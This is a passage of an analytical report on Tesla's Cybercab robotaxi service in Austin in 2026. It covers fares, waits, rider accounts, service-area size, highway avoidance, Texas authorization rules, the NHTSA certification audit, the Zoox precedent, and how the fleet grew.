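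Merritt also compared prices for a single 15-minute ride: $9.65 in a Cybercab, $16.99 in a Model Y and $21 with Uber, including a tip. He gave no distance, but under the old formula $9.65 would cover 4.75 miles, an average of 19 mph, which is plausible in a city. The Model Y price is almost exactly the $17 that BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi Pricing Changes in Austin* had calculated for ten miles, which would mean averaging 40 mph. So Tesla was probably charging close to that formula for the Cybercab at that moment, and well above it for the Model Y.

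A five-mile Cybercab ride in September probably cost between $7 and $10. The lower figure is based on Tegtmeyer's average of $1.41 a mile, and the higher one on the March formula.

The Cybercab was 54 percent cheaper than Uber on Merritt's ride, though a rider who doesn't tip would have saved less. He also compared his four Model Y rides with a $33 Uber trip on the same day, but that comparison is weaker because the Uber trip was a different one and its distance is unknown.

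The best comparison with Waymo in Texas comes from Dallas, where Waymo quoted $13.93 for the trip that cost $6.15 in a Tesla. In San Francisco, the price-comparison app Obi found that Tesla was consistently cheaper than Uber, Lyft and Waymo but slower to pick people up, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). Tesla was therefore already undercutting its rivals with the Model Y, though these fares don't show whether it could make money charging them.

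Merritt's longest test, about three hours of Cybercab rides, cost $92.51, Jin (2026) reported in *Без руля, педалей и водителя, вдвое дешевле, чем на обычном такси*. Merritt estimated that the same time in Ubers would have cost about $200. Jin's article appeared just before midnight Austin time on 4 September, which is further evidence that Tesla was charging by the end of the first public day.

### Waiting times

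In the spring, low fares had been of limited use because cars were hard to get. A Reuters reporter checked the Austin service eight times a day for three weeks in April, according to TechDefused. The wait was longer than 15 minutes about half the time, and no car was available in 27 percent of attempts. The Star's *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026) reported that another Reuters reporter, in Dallas, needed nearly two hours for a five-mile trip that usually takes 20 minutes.

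Bloomberg found much the same in Austin a little later. Its reporter waited up to 30 minutes and sometimes couldn't book because of "high service demand", according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). One car arrived but did not start the trip, and the support agent advised booking another, which was 13 minutes away.

The first reports about the Cybercab were much better. On 4 September riders posted about a two-minute wait, according to BASENOR. BASENOR's *Cybercab at Launch* (2026) reported that Omar Qazi called a Cybercab while finishing a meal at a barbecue restaurant and found it there when he walked out. People who gave up on getting a car are less likely to have posted about it, and nobody seems to have repeated Reuters' systematic checks in September.

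Qazi's later posts were less positive. BASENOR's *Cybercab Wait Times and UX* (2026) reported long waits on 7 September, based on one of those posts. A week later he wrote that the launch rush had subsided and waits were "not too bad", but that Tesla needed more cars to keep them consistently at five to ten minutes. His complaint about supply is more convincing than his praise because he likes the product.

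BASENOR also wrote that Tesla was aiming for a wait of seven minutes, which is probably a misunderstanding. Qazi had been discussing riders who don't show up, and seven minutes is how long a car waits for its rider. He suggested that Tesla cancel after three minutes unless the rider taps a button to say they are coming.

### What the first riders reported

Merritt gave the most detailed favorable account. His longest ride took about 40 minutes, and he never had to contact support. He reported no strange maneuvers, jerks or hesitation. He credited this to version 15 of FSD, although Tesla had not confirmed which version the car used. He got used to the missing mirrors surprisingly quickly.

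His only complaint was that he sometimes had to walk a little at pickup or drop-off. Bloomberg's reporter had the same problem with Model Ys in the spring. Cars stopped across the street or several buildings away, and one dropped the reporter in an alley, where it briefly blocked a truck. The problem seems to persist in the Cybercab, which makes sense if the cause is how the software chooses where to stop.

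Merritt also described leaning the seat all the way back and closing his eyes. Tesla tells passengers to keep the seat back within 35 degrees of vertical, because reclining further increases the risk of injury in a crash. Merritt probably exaggerated how far the seat reclined, since a Tesla survey that same week listed fully reclining seats among the improvements riders could request. Riders could pick up to three, and the other options included heated seats, a tray table, a wireless phone charger and more storage.

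Merritt, Qazi and Tegtmeyer are enthusiasts who had all been guests at the launch event. They can still be right about what they saw, and the prices Merritt reported and the waits Qazi reported are specific enough for other riders to contradict. Their accounts are almost no evidence of safety, because even a car that crashes far more often than a human driver would probably complete a few dozen trips smoothly.

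Tesla's rules may also affect what people post, because the company can suspend riders who share footage of someone breaking the rules or misusing the car. This doesn't apply to complaints about a bad ride, but someone who makes a living from Tesla videos has a reason to be careful.

The clearest account from a rider with no known connection to Tesla is a post on Austin's Reddit forum, which Lambert reported on 14 September. The rider paid $20, which Lambert considered roughly normal for the market, and complained about the route.

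## The service area and the routes the cars could not take

Neither Tesla nor any outside observer seems to have published a map or measurement of the Cybercab's own service area in September 2026. The car most likely shared the Model Y's area, which covered roughly 245 to 273 square miles on Tesla's map, but riders could probably book trips in only about 160 square miles of it. The cars also avoided highways, which is probably a large part of why the Reddit rider's ten-minute trip took 70 minutes.

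### The Cybercab's area in September

Tesla offered Cybercab rides in "limited areas of Austin, Texas", a phrase from its website that GDN Online and others repeated. A January 2026 copy of Tesla's *Get Started With Robotaxi* uses the same words for the Model Y service, which already covered about 245 square miles by then, so the phrase is no evidence that the Cybercab had a smaller zone.

Omar Qazi indicated on launch day that the Cybercab used the existing Austin geofence, the mapped zone where trips must start and end, according to Alvarez. Qazi doesn't speak for Tesla, but his account fits the booking process, in which riders see the same map whichever car Tesla sends.

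A single map in the app doesn't prove that the Model Y and the Cybercab could both go everywhere on it. From January to June 2026, Tesla let Model Ys with a safety monitor drive throughout the service area but kept its unsupervised ones in a small part of it. Tesla could have restricted the Cybercab in the same way.

The trips people took are better evidence. Within two weeks of the launch, one Cybercab had taken a passenger through East Austin on a trip between two places in north Austin, and another had driven Joe Tegtmeyer 19.4 miles. A square of 245 square miles is less than 16 miles on a side, so a ride that long would be hard to fit into a small zone unless the route was very winding. Tesla clearly didn't confine the Cybercab to a few downtown blocks, though it may still have closed some neighborhoods to it.

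### How the Model Y area grew

Tesla enlarged the Austin service area four times in its first four months. It did not change the boundary over the winter, when it began removing the monitors.

| Date | Whole service area, in square miles | Where passengers could ride without a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | about 20 | nowhere |
| 14 July 2025 | about 42 | nowhere |
| 3 August 2025 | about 80 | nowhere |
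| 26 August 2025 | about 170 | nowhere |
| 26 October 2025 | about 245 | nowhere |
| 22 January 2026 | about 245 | a small part, in South Austin |
| 3 June 2026 | "the entire Austin Metro area" (Tesla gave no figure) | the whole service area |
| Early November 2026 | 273 | the whole service area |

The first three sizes come from TeslaMagz's *Tesla grows Robotaxi service area in Austin* (2025). Other counts differ slightly. Tesla North's *Tesla Expands Robotaxi Service Area in Austin Ahead of Public Launch* (2025) put the original area at 18 square miles and gave 171 for late August, then corrected that to Tesla's figure of 173. For October, Particle.news' *Tesla Expands Austin Robotaxi Zone to 243 Square Miles* attributed the 243 figure to tracking data, and Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised 'Robotaxi' area in Austin* rounded it to 245.

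The largest disagreement about the service area's size before 2026 concerns early August 2025. Reporters gave 80 square miles, but Tesla later announced that it had expanded the area from 91 to 173 square miles, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla Robotaxi service geofence area in Austin expands more than 850%* (2025). Outsiders were probably tracing the outline shown in the app, which would explain an error of that size. Tesla's figure of 91 is more likely to be right because Tesla set the boundary.

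TeslaMagz noted that the October service area equaled nearly 80 percent of Austin's land area. The zone didn't have to follow the city limits, so it may have covered a smaller share of the city itself.

### What "the entire Austin Metro area" meant

On 3 June 2026 Tesla announced "Unsupervised Robotaxi now in the entire Austin Metro area". Estimates of the resulting zone range from about 245 square miles to more than 4,000. Most of the disagreement comes from confusing the whole service area with the smaller zone open to unsupervised cars, and from reading "Metro area" literally.

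Until that day, unsupervised Model Ys could operate only in a small part of South Austin, according to Electrek's *Tesla expands ‘Robotaxi’ to entire Austin metro*. Quartz (2026) repeated Electrek's description, so it doesn't independently confirm it. Tesla had enlarged that area slightly in March.

Sawyer Merritt posted on the morning of 3 June that the unsupervised operating area had more than doubled. BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi Zone in Austin More Than Doubles in Size* (2026) reported his post and put the new zone at about 245 square miles, the same size as the existing service area. If both claims are right, the unsupervised zone had previously covered less than about 120 square miles.

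Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy posted about an hour and a half after Merritt that unsupervised rides were available in "the greater Austin area". BASENOR then added an update saying that the service now extended beyond 245 square miles, although Elluswamy's post gave no size.

Teslarati, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026), said the doubling applied to the whole geofence, which would have made it at least 490 square miles. Teslarati also said the area included the suburbs of Pflugerville and Manor, the I-35 highway, Tesla's factory and the airport.

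Tesla Oracle's *Tesla expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service to the entire Austin Metro Area* gave the largest figure, about 4,285.7 square miles. This is the size of the Austin metropolitan area, a statistical region of five counties that includes a lot of farmland. Electrek's "potentially thousands of square miles" probably rests on the same reading. Neither outlet measured the zone shown in the app.

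TeslaMagz was very likely correct to describe the June change as lifting the remaining limits on unsupervised cars inside Tesla's existing area. Tesla's advertised Austin map covered 273 square miles in early November. If Tesla had opened 490 square miles in June, let alone 4,000, it would have had to withdraw from much of that territory by then, and there is no report that it did. Tesla could have added the extra 28 square miles in June or later, so 245 to 273 square miles is a fair range for September.

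### How much of the map riders could use

A Tesla fan named Koby Pierce seems to be the only person who measured how much of the Austin map was usable. He ran the Robotaxi app in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer, and found that the app accepted a pickup or drop-off in 160 of the map's 273 square miles, or 59 percent. The news site Not a Tesla App published his results on 5 November, and Schock (2026) summarized them in German in *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio*.

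Schock's article was a second-hand summary prepared with AI tools, so the number may be unreliable. Pierce also tested the app well after the September launch, and Tesla may have changed the closed areas in between. But Pierce is a Tesla fan with little reason to make the company's map look worse than it is, and he found gaps in all four Texas cities he tested. The app accepted 73 percent of the advertised area in Fort Worth, 74 percent in Houston and 78 percent in Dallas.

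Tesla often blocked airports, rail crossings, parks and thinly populated land, so the bookable part of Austin included 83 percent of the residents inside the service area's boundary. The other 17 percent were spread over 41 percent of the land, making the bookable land more than three times as densely populated as the rest. Most residents would therefore have noticed the gaps mainly when they wanted to go somewhere unusual.

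Teslarati's list put Austin's airport inside the June zone, but that did not guarantee that Tesla would pick up riders there. When Tesla opened in San Antonio in November, the boundary of its service area enclosed the airport even though Tesla did not plan to serve it, according to Schock.

Ethan McKanna ran into the same problem in Houston. He created Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that estimates the size of driverless fleets and service areas, and he worked at Tesla in the summer of 2026. Tesla had opened in Houston in April with a service area of about 24 square miles northwest of the city, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026). On 26 October it extended the area downtown in the shape of a rocket and announced, "Houston, we have liftoff."

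*Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the app rejected a pickup pin McKanna placed downtown, well inside the rocket-shaped service area. McKanna wrote that driverless-taxi maps are often "kind of fake" because the cars don't go everywhere inside the published line, but he called Houston by far the worst case he had seen. By Pierce's count, more of the map was closed in Austin (41 percent) than in Houston (26 percent). McKanna probably called Houston worse because its closed area included downtown, where a closure affects riders more than it would in an open field.

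### Cars per square mile

A larger area gives riders more destinations but spreads the cars more thinly unless Tesla adds enough of them. In August 2025 Tesla enlarged the zone by 90 percent, by its own figures, and the fleet by 50 percent, according to Tesla North. The number of cars per square mile therefore fell by about a fifth.

The June 2026 expansion spread the unsupervised cars more thinly. CleanTechnica reported that Robotaxi Tracker had listed 27 of them in Austin on 13 May, but only 20 when Tesla opened the whole area to them. There was then about one car for every 12 square miles. Electrek's editor called the larger zone a bigger circle around a handful of cars, which is harsh but fits these numbers.

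The Cybercab calculation starts from the 45 cars that Tesla had registered in Texas on the eve of the launch, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). Assigning all of them to Austin is reasonable because Dallas, the second city to get the car, did not get it until November, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. The table also estimates the distance to the nearest car.

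| Area assumed | Square miles | Square miles per Cybercab | Average distance to the nearest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookable area, as Pierce measured it | 160 | 3.6 | 0.9 miles |
| Service area since October 2025 | 245 | 5.4 | 1.2 miles |
| Metropolitan area, rounded down | 4,000 | 89 | 4.7 miles |

These are straight-line distances that assume the cars are scattered at random. The average distance to the nearest car is then half the square root of the area per car. Quadrupling that area doubles the distance, so as the zone grows, waits lengthen more slowly than the density of cars falls.

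These figures hold only if every registered Cybercab was on the road and free. If half of them were charging, being cleaned or carrying somebody else, the area per available car would double and the distances would grow by about 40 percent. Cars also cluster where people request them, so the nearest one tends to be closer for riders downtown and farther for those near the edge. A rider who didn't mind which car came could get a Model Y, so the wait for either kind of Robotaxi would have been shorter than the Cybercab figures imply.

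Waymo concentrated its Austin cars in a smaller area. In March 2026 it had more than 100 cars on 90 square miles, according to Electrek. Tesla then had 37 to 42 Model Ys on about 245 square miles, and most of them still carried monitors. Waymo had more than six times as many cars per square mile. The 45 Cybercabs alone would have been spread about as thinly as Tesla's whole Austin fleet had been that spring.

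### The 70-minute trip

The rider on Austin's Reddit forum had booked a Cybercab from 99 Ranch Market, an Asian supermarket, to the Domain, a shopping and office district. Both are in north Austin, normally about ten minutes apart by highway. The car took "a massive south detour through East Austin", and the trip lasted 70 minutes, according to Lambert.

One rider jokingly titled his post "My Cybercab held me hostage for an hour". Other riders pointed out that passengers can end a trip at any time and call another car, but the app gave no trip times and had not warned him of the detour.

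Other people in the thread suggested an explanation, and he agreed. Tesla's robotaxis do not use highways such as MoPac and US-183, the fast roads in that part of the city. Riders report that the cars also avoid street-level rail crossings. The tracks of the Red Line, a commuter railway, ran between the car and the Domain. The car drove south on ordinary streets, parallel to the tracks, until it could cross them on a bridge in East Austin, and then drove back north.

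Under the last reported pricing formula for Austin, the passenger's $20 fare would cover about 12 miles. A ten-minute highway trip is unlikely to be longer than ten miles, which would have cost at most $17, so Tesla probably charged him for at least part of the detour. Higher demand at that hour could also explain the difference. The car may have driven farther than the fare suggests, because 12 miles in 70 minutes is only about 10 mph, slow even for city streets.

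This is one rider's account, and the explanation comes from other riders, not Tesla. The part about highways is well supported, since Electrek had listed highway avoidance among Robotaxi's problems in August, before any member of the public had ridden in a Cybercab. The part about rail crossings is less certain. Pierce found that the app often refused pickups and drop-offs near them, which shows that Tesla is cautious about crossings but not that its cars avoid driving over them. If Tesla does avoid crossings, it is probably because a stalled Cybercab would be hard to move off the tracks quickly.

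The trip was probably close to a worst case, because the destination was on the far side of the Red Line tracks and the direct route used a highway. A passenger who stayed on one side of the tracks would have had no reason to go through East Austin. The problem also arose in Houston, where Tesla ran only Model Ys and the app quoted McKanna about 40 minutes for a two-block trip. That quote suggests that Tesla had begun showing riders a travel time by late October, which would at least have warned the Austin rider.

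### Whether the cars could use highways

Tesla's description of the Cybercab seems to contradict the riders' accounts. Tesla wrote on its support page that the car can navigate "city streets, highways, complicated intersections, and parking lots". PC Mag quoted this passage, which appears in APH Networks' *Tesla's No-Steering-Wheel Cybercab Hits Austin Streets*. Tesla's rider guide also explains how the car pulls over on a highway.

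The two accounts are compatible if Tesla was describing what the car is designed to do, since the company decides separately which roads to open to passengers. The guide's instructions suggest that Tesla was preparing for highway trips, but they don't show that it had begun to offer them. The presence of I-35 inside the service area doesn't show this either, since a car can pick people up on both sides of a highway without driving on it.

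On Tesla's earlier highway trips, in Model Ys, the monitor sat in the driver's seat. Monitors still sat there when the service area reached 243 square miles in the autumn of 2025, according to Briefly's *Tesla expands Robotaxi geofence, but not the garage*. An employee behind the wheel could take over at 65 mph. Tesla lost that safeguard when it removed the monitors, which is probably why the unsupervised cars stayed on slower roads.

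Tesla can't repeat this cautious first step in a Cybercab. An employee riding along could press the stop button but could not steer or brake, so the software would have to handle highway traffic alone from the first trip. Tesla could try highways with empty cars, or with unsupervised Model Ys, before taking Cybercab passengers on them.

No published account up to early December 2026 seems to describe a Cybercab carrying a passenger on an Austin highway. This is fairly good evidence that such trips had not begun, because the enthusiasts who filmed their first Cybercab rides within hours would surely have filmed their first one on MoPac.

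## Texas permission and the federal safety review

To carry paying passengers in the Cybercab, Tesla needed authorization from Texas to run driverless cars commercially and a certificate that the car meets federal safety standards. Under US law, the manufacturer issues that certificate itself. Tesla did so, and NHTSA began examining Tesla's reasons for certifying the car on the day of the launch. Neither the authorization nor the certificate seems to have required Tesla to show an official how well the car drives.

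### What Texas requires

When Tesla opened its Model Y service in June 2025, Texas did not require driverless-taxi companies to hold an authorization, and a 2017 state law barred cities such as Austin from making their own rules. The legislature introduced an authorization requirement in Senate Bill 2807, which it passed in 2025. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but at first it only let state agencies start preparing, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The department was taking applications by 21 April 2026, as it announced in *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026), and has enforced the requirement since 28 May.

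The law covers any company that carries goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) lists the company's duties. It must hold the authorization and file a plan with the Texas Department of Public Safety for how police and firefighters should deal with its cars. It must register and insure the cars and equip each with a device that lets investigators retrieve data after a collision. The cars must be able to obey traffic law and, if the driving system fails, reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe.

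TxDMV relies mostly on companies' own statements that they meet these requirements. Applicants give basic company information and certify that each vehicle complies, according to a department statement quoted by The Dallas Express. The published conditions do not seem to include a road test, a minimum number of test miles or a limit on crashes.

The department has more power once the cars are on the road. It can restrict a company's operations or revoke its authorization, and it investigates incidents that could lead to serious injury or death. Since June it has also taken complaints from the public, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). State and local police enforce the traffic laws. Texas therefore lets companies start easily and relies on being able to stop them later. This works better for repeated problems, such as a car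 that keeps blocking intersections, than for a rare fault that first shows up in a fatal crash.

TxDMV very likely authorized Tesla in April or May 2026, but the exact date is unclear. Tesla was already carrying passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat when enforcement began on 28 May, and there is no report that it stopped. Six days later it opened its whole Austin service area to unsupervised cars, which it is unlikely to have done without authorization.

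That authorization probably covered the Cybercab too. *Chapter 220* (2025), TxDMV's rules for the new law, describes an authorization to operate "one or more" automated vehicles, so a company doesn't seem to need a separate authorization for each model. But Tesla would still have had to certify that the Cybercab meets the state's conditions.

One of those conditions is that the car must use an automated driving system that complies with federal law, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026). If NHTSA decided that the Cybercab breaks a federal standard, TxDMV might therefore have grounds to act as well. Tesla could answer that a missing brake pedal is a feature of the car, not of the driving system that the condition covers.

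Tesla also needs a ride-hailing license, the kind Uber and Lyft hold, from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. It covers the business of selling rides through an app, including how the company discloses fares, and has little to do with whether the car is safe. Tesla got the license in August 2025, weeks after it first charged Model Y passengers. It ran for a year, so Tesla would have had to renew it shortly before the Cybercab launch.

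### Self-certification and exemptions

No federal official approves a new car before it goes on sale in the United States. The manufacturer works out which Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards apply, satisfies itself that the car meets them and puts a label on each car saying so. NHTSA can check afterwards, but it does not audit every new model. Condon reported that the agency investigates only certifications it believes might violate the rules.

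NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), a formal demand for information, quotes the two most relevant legal provisions. A company may not sell a car, or introduce it into interstate commerce, unless the car complies with the standards and has a certificate. The company also may not issue the certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect.

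Under the second provision, NHTSA's disagreement with Tesla's reading of a standard would not by itself make the certificate unlawful, because Tesla might have had a reasonable basis for that reading. The car would still fail the standard, though, and Tesla would normally have to recall it.

WardsAuto noted that Tesla had not sold any Cybercabs when the service opened. This probably doesn't help Tesla much, since the law covers more than sales.

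A manufacturer whose car does not meet a federal safety standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption by admitting the shortfall and arguing that the car is still safe enough. The agency reviews the request before the company can use the car commercially, and the law caps production at 2,500 exempted vehicles a year, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

That cap explains why Tesla chose to certify the car. Tesla says its factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, so at full capacity it would use up a year's exemption in about a week. An exemption would have been enough for the Austin launch, but not for Musk's plan to build millions of the cars.

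### Which standards are in dispute

NHTSA had already removed some of the obstacles in March 2022, when it rewrote the occupant protection standards, which cover features such as seat belts and airbags, to account for cars with no steering wheel. A car without manual controls legally has no driver's seat, and the rule requires the left front seat to protect its occupant as a passenger seat would. The Cybercab's seat-sensing radar fits that approach.

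The 2022 rule did not change the standards on braking, lighting, mirrors and controls, which are meant to help a driver avoid a crash. Most of NHTSA's technical questions to Tesla are about these standards.

| Federal standard | What NHTSA wants to know | Planned change to the standard |
|---|---|---|
| No. 101, controls and displays | Whether the car has the required controls, warning lights and indicators | None named |
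| No. 102, transmission | Whether and how the car displays its shift position | None named |
| No. 108, lighting | Whether a person can work the turn signals by hand, and whether turning the steering wheel cancels them | In preparation |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Whether the car has inside and outside mirrors and a rear-camera image | In preparation |
| No. 135, brakes | How the car meets a rule that a foot control must activate the brakes | Proposed, with comments due by 27 July 2026 |

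The last column is based on NHTSA's announcement of the audit. In it, NHTSA mentioned eight planned rule changes but named only four subjects: brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors. The other four may include controls and transmissions.

The brake standard is the hardest for Tesla to meet. It requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", and Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, notes that Tesla openly says the car has none. The standard also requires a hand or foot control for the parking brake, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. A car could meet some of the other requirements in unusual ways, such as by showing the rear-camera image on the touchscreen, but it is hard to see how a car without a pedal could meet this one as written.

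### How Tesla could defend the certificate

Tesla has not published its legal reasoning, but NHTSA's questions show which defenses the agency expects.

One argument Tesla could make is that the standards in question do not apply to the Cybercab, because regulators wrote them for human drivers and never considered a car that does all the driving itself. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, thought this would be the core of Tesla's case. NHTSA asked the company to list every requirement it considers inapplicable, explain why, and state whether the certificate depends on that claim.

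This argument rests on a sensible idea. A brake pedal is useless in a car that nobody inside is supposed to drive, and a mirror adjusted for a driver's eyes doesn't help a camera. NHTSA agrees that the rules are out of date, but they are still binding. When it announced the audit, the agency said that "existing standards remain in force" until it finishes the new ones.

NHTSA's past behavior also counts against Tesla. In November 2015, Google asked the agency how the standards applied to a planned car without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA replied in February 2016 that it would treat the software as the driver for many purposes, but it would not interpret away the requirement for a foot-operated brake. According to NHTSA's summary, its current proposal would remove the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles designed never to have a human driver. The agency would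 have little reason to do this if the requirement didn't cover such cars today. Tesla could reply that NHTSA is only clarifying the wording, as agencies sometimes do, but "foot control" is already fairly clear.

Tesla's other possible defense is that it may have certified the car with a steering wheel and pedals temporarily attached. NHTSA asked whether a human could drive the Cybercab with such controls, whether Tesla relied on them to certify the car, and which standards they were supposed to satisfy. The agency had some reason to ask, since some prototypes had controls. NHTSA itself describes the car only as lacking "permanently attached" controls, which leaves open the possibility of temporary ones.

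This defense would get around the wording of the brake standard, but it would probably create a problem under the federal law that prohibits a manufacturer from knowingly making required safety equipment inoperative. If the car needed a pedal to pass, Tesla would have to explain why it could remove it before the car carried passengers. NHTSA asked Tesla that question.

Of the two defenses, Tesla seems more likely to rely mainly on the claim that the standards don't apply, because it fits the company's view of the Cybercab as a car that never needs a driver. That claim looks likely to fail on brakes if NHTSA reads the rules as it has before. It may do better on mirrors and turn signals, where Tesla can at least argue that cameras and software do the job the standard was written for.

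### The audit up to December

NHTSA opened the audit on 3 September 2026 and announced it the next day. The audit is meant to examine "the process and technical data" behind Tesla's certificate and covers an estimated 1,000 cars, according to the opening document, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Fewer cars were carrying passengers, since the same document describes the Austin deployment as "a small number" of vehicles and Texas had registered only 45. The estimate probably includes cars that Tesla had built, or was about to build, under the same certificate.

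A week later, on 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla the Special Order, which contained 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath by 30 September. For every standard, the company had to explain how it decided that the car complies and whether it relied on physical tests, engineering analysis or simulation. It also had to hand over any evidence that the car does not comply, even from tests it had discarded as invalid.

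Besides asking about pedals and mirrors, NHTSA asked how many Cybercabs there are, where they operate or will operate, and under what limits on speed, road type, area, weather and time of day. It also asked how Tesla plans to expand. The answers would settle several open questions about the Austin service, including whether Tesla allows the cars on highways.

Lambert wrote that $139 million was at stake. That is the legal maximum, and Tesla could hardly reach it by answering late. The fine for failing to respond fully or truthfully is up to $27,874 a day, so a single continuing violation would take almost 14 years to reach $139 million. Executives may worry more about the personal risk, because a Tesla officer has to sign the answers, and falsifying or withholding information can lead to up to 15 years in prison.

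Tesla asked for eight more weeks, according to Rivers. NHTSA gave it 30 days, which moved the deadline to 30 October. On 23 October EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reported that the agency had not announced any finding that the car violates the rules.

Tesla did answer, but the public version of its response is a single sentence, Rivers reported on 6 November: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Tesla had also cited trade secrets in March, when it refused to tell Senator Markey how many remote operators it employs. Some of the material, such as the expansion plans and test data, probably is commercially sensitive. It is harder to see why Tesla's list of applicable federal standards would be, since the standards are public. NHTSA can reject a claim of confidentiality, so parts of the response could still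 be made public.

The audit seems to have been at this stage in early December 2026. There is no report of a decision by NHTSA, an application by Tesla for an exemption, or an order to take the cars off the road.

The new brake rule also seems to be unfinished. In September NHTSA said it expected to complete its rule changes "in the coming months", and the brake proposal was ahead of the rest because its public comment period had already closed. Finishing the rule would remove Tesla's biggest problem for future cars, but not automatically for cars already built, because a car has to meet the standards in force when it is built.

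### The Zoox precedent

In 2022 Zoox, a driverless-taxi company owned by Amazon, tried the approach Tesla is now taking. It certified its own carriage-style car, which has no steering wheel or pedals, as meeting the existing rules without an exemption. NHTSA opened an investigation. According to Axios, the two sides disagreed for about two years before Zoox gave in and agreed to apply for an exemption.

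In August 2025 NHTSA granted Zoox a limited exemption to demonstrate its cars on public roads and closed the investigation. The agency simplified the process for full exemptions the same year, and Zoox was the first company to get one under the new process. The approval came in July 2026, weeks before the Cybercab launch, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026). Zoox could then start charging passengers.

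| | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer certified the car | 2022 | By September 2026 |
| NHTSA's response | Investigation, then a standoff of about two years | Audit opened on launch day |
| Federal exemption | July 2026 | None |
| Production limit | 2,500 a year | None, if the certificate stands |
| Paid rides | Only after the exemption | Almost certainly from the first public day |

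The comparison with Zoox weakens Tesla's legal argument. Zoox made essentially the same claim about essentially the same kind of car and eventually accepted that it needed an exemption. But Zoox never got a ruling, and it may have given up because a long fight with its regulator was delaying it, not because it was sure to lose.

The politics have also changed since 2022, and NHTSA now wants to remove the requirements that Tesla may be breaking. Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, told investors before the launch that the company had "a great relationship" with the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, and had been open about its plans for years. He added that he didn't want to say they were "in lockstep". Axios called Tesla's approach a game of chicken, in which the company is betting that its reading of the rules will stand or that Washington will change them before anyone forces a decision.

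Tesla will probably win that bet in practice, even if its legal argument is weak. NHTSA has little reason to order a recall over a missing pedal when it plans to stop requiring one within months, especially since fitting one would mean redesigning the car. It could keep the audit open until the new rules are ready, then deal with the older cars separately. Manufacturers can ask NHTSA to excuse them from a recall if a violation makes no real difference to safety, and Tesla would have a decent case that a missing pedal makes none in a car with no driver.

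NHTSA could still find that the Cybercab violates one or more standards, seek fines and order Tesla to fix the cars. Tesla would then have to fight the decision or follow Zoox and apply for an exemption. That would hardly affect a fleet of a few dozen cars in Austin, but it would limit production until the new rules arrived. If NHTSA instead accepted the certificate outright, Zoox could reasonably complain of unfair treatment, and other companies could build any number of cars without controls and skip the exemption process.

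None of these outcomes would establish whether the Cybercab drives safely. The audit covers whether the car has the equipment that the rules require, and no federal standard sets how well driving software must drive.

### Crashes since the launch

Crash reports are the most direct public evidence on that question. NHTSA requires companies that operate automated cars to report crashes above a certain severity, and it publishes the reports after a delay.

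Press coverage of the audit gives neither the number of Cybercab crashes nor the miles the car has driven. There may still have been crashes, since minor ones rarely make the news. Tesla has also asked NHTSA in the past to withhold the company's crash descriptions, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge who was at fault.

According to Condon, NHTSA is separately investigating Tesla's driving software over crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian, and over cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road; it is also examining why Tesla apparently failed to report crashes promptly. If Tesla is slow to report crashes, a low count in the first months would be even less reassuring.

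Even a complete count of crashes would have revealed little about the Cybercab's safety at first, because the fleet was so small. If all 45 registered Cybercabs had driven 100 miles a day, they would have covered 135,000 miles in the first month. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so human drivers would most likely have covered that distance without one. A Cybercab fleet that crashed twice as often would probably have had no such crashes in the first month either.

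## Growth of the Cybercab fleet and plans to sell the car

By 26 November 2026 Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, about 25 times as many as just before the launch, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). It is much less clear how many were carrying passengers, because Tesla rarely gives that number and the published counts measure different things.

### What the counts measure

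The broadest count covers the cars that Tesla may run without a driver. Texas keeps a list of them, but Tesla decides which cars to add and when. Engadget, citing the New York Times, reported 314 authorized Teslas at the launch, including 45 Cybercabs. Xinhua reported 420 registered Teslas as of the evening before, also including 45 Cybercabs. The reports differ only in the number of Model Ys (269 or 375), possibly because the Times used an older copy of the list.

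Some registered cars may not be working taxis, and Engadget pointed out that some of the 45 Cybercabs might have been test cars. Counts of cars seen on the road rely on sightings reported by riders and other enthusiasts, so they miss any car that nobody has reported. A running total can also include cars that have since gone out of service. On launch day, according to ABC News, Robotaxi Tracker counted more than 200 unsupervised Teslas in six cities. That was about half the number Xinhua found on the list for Texas alone.

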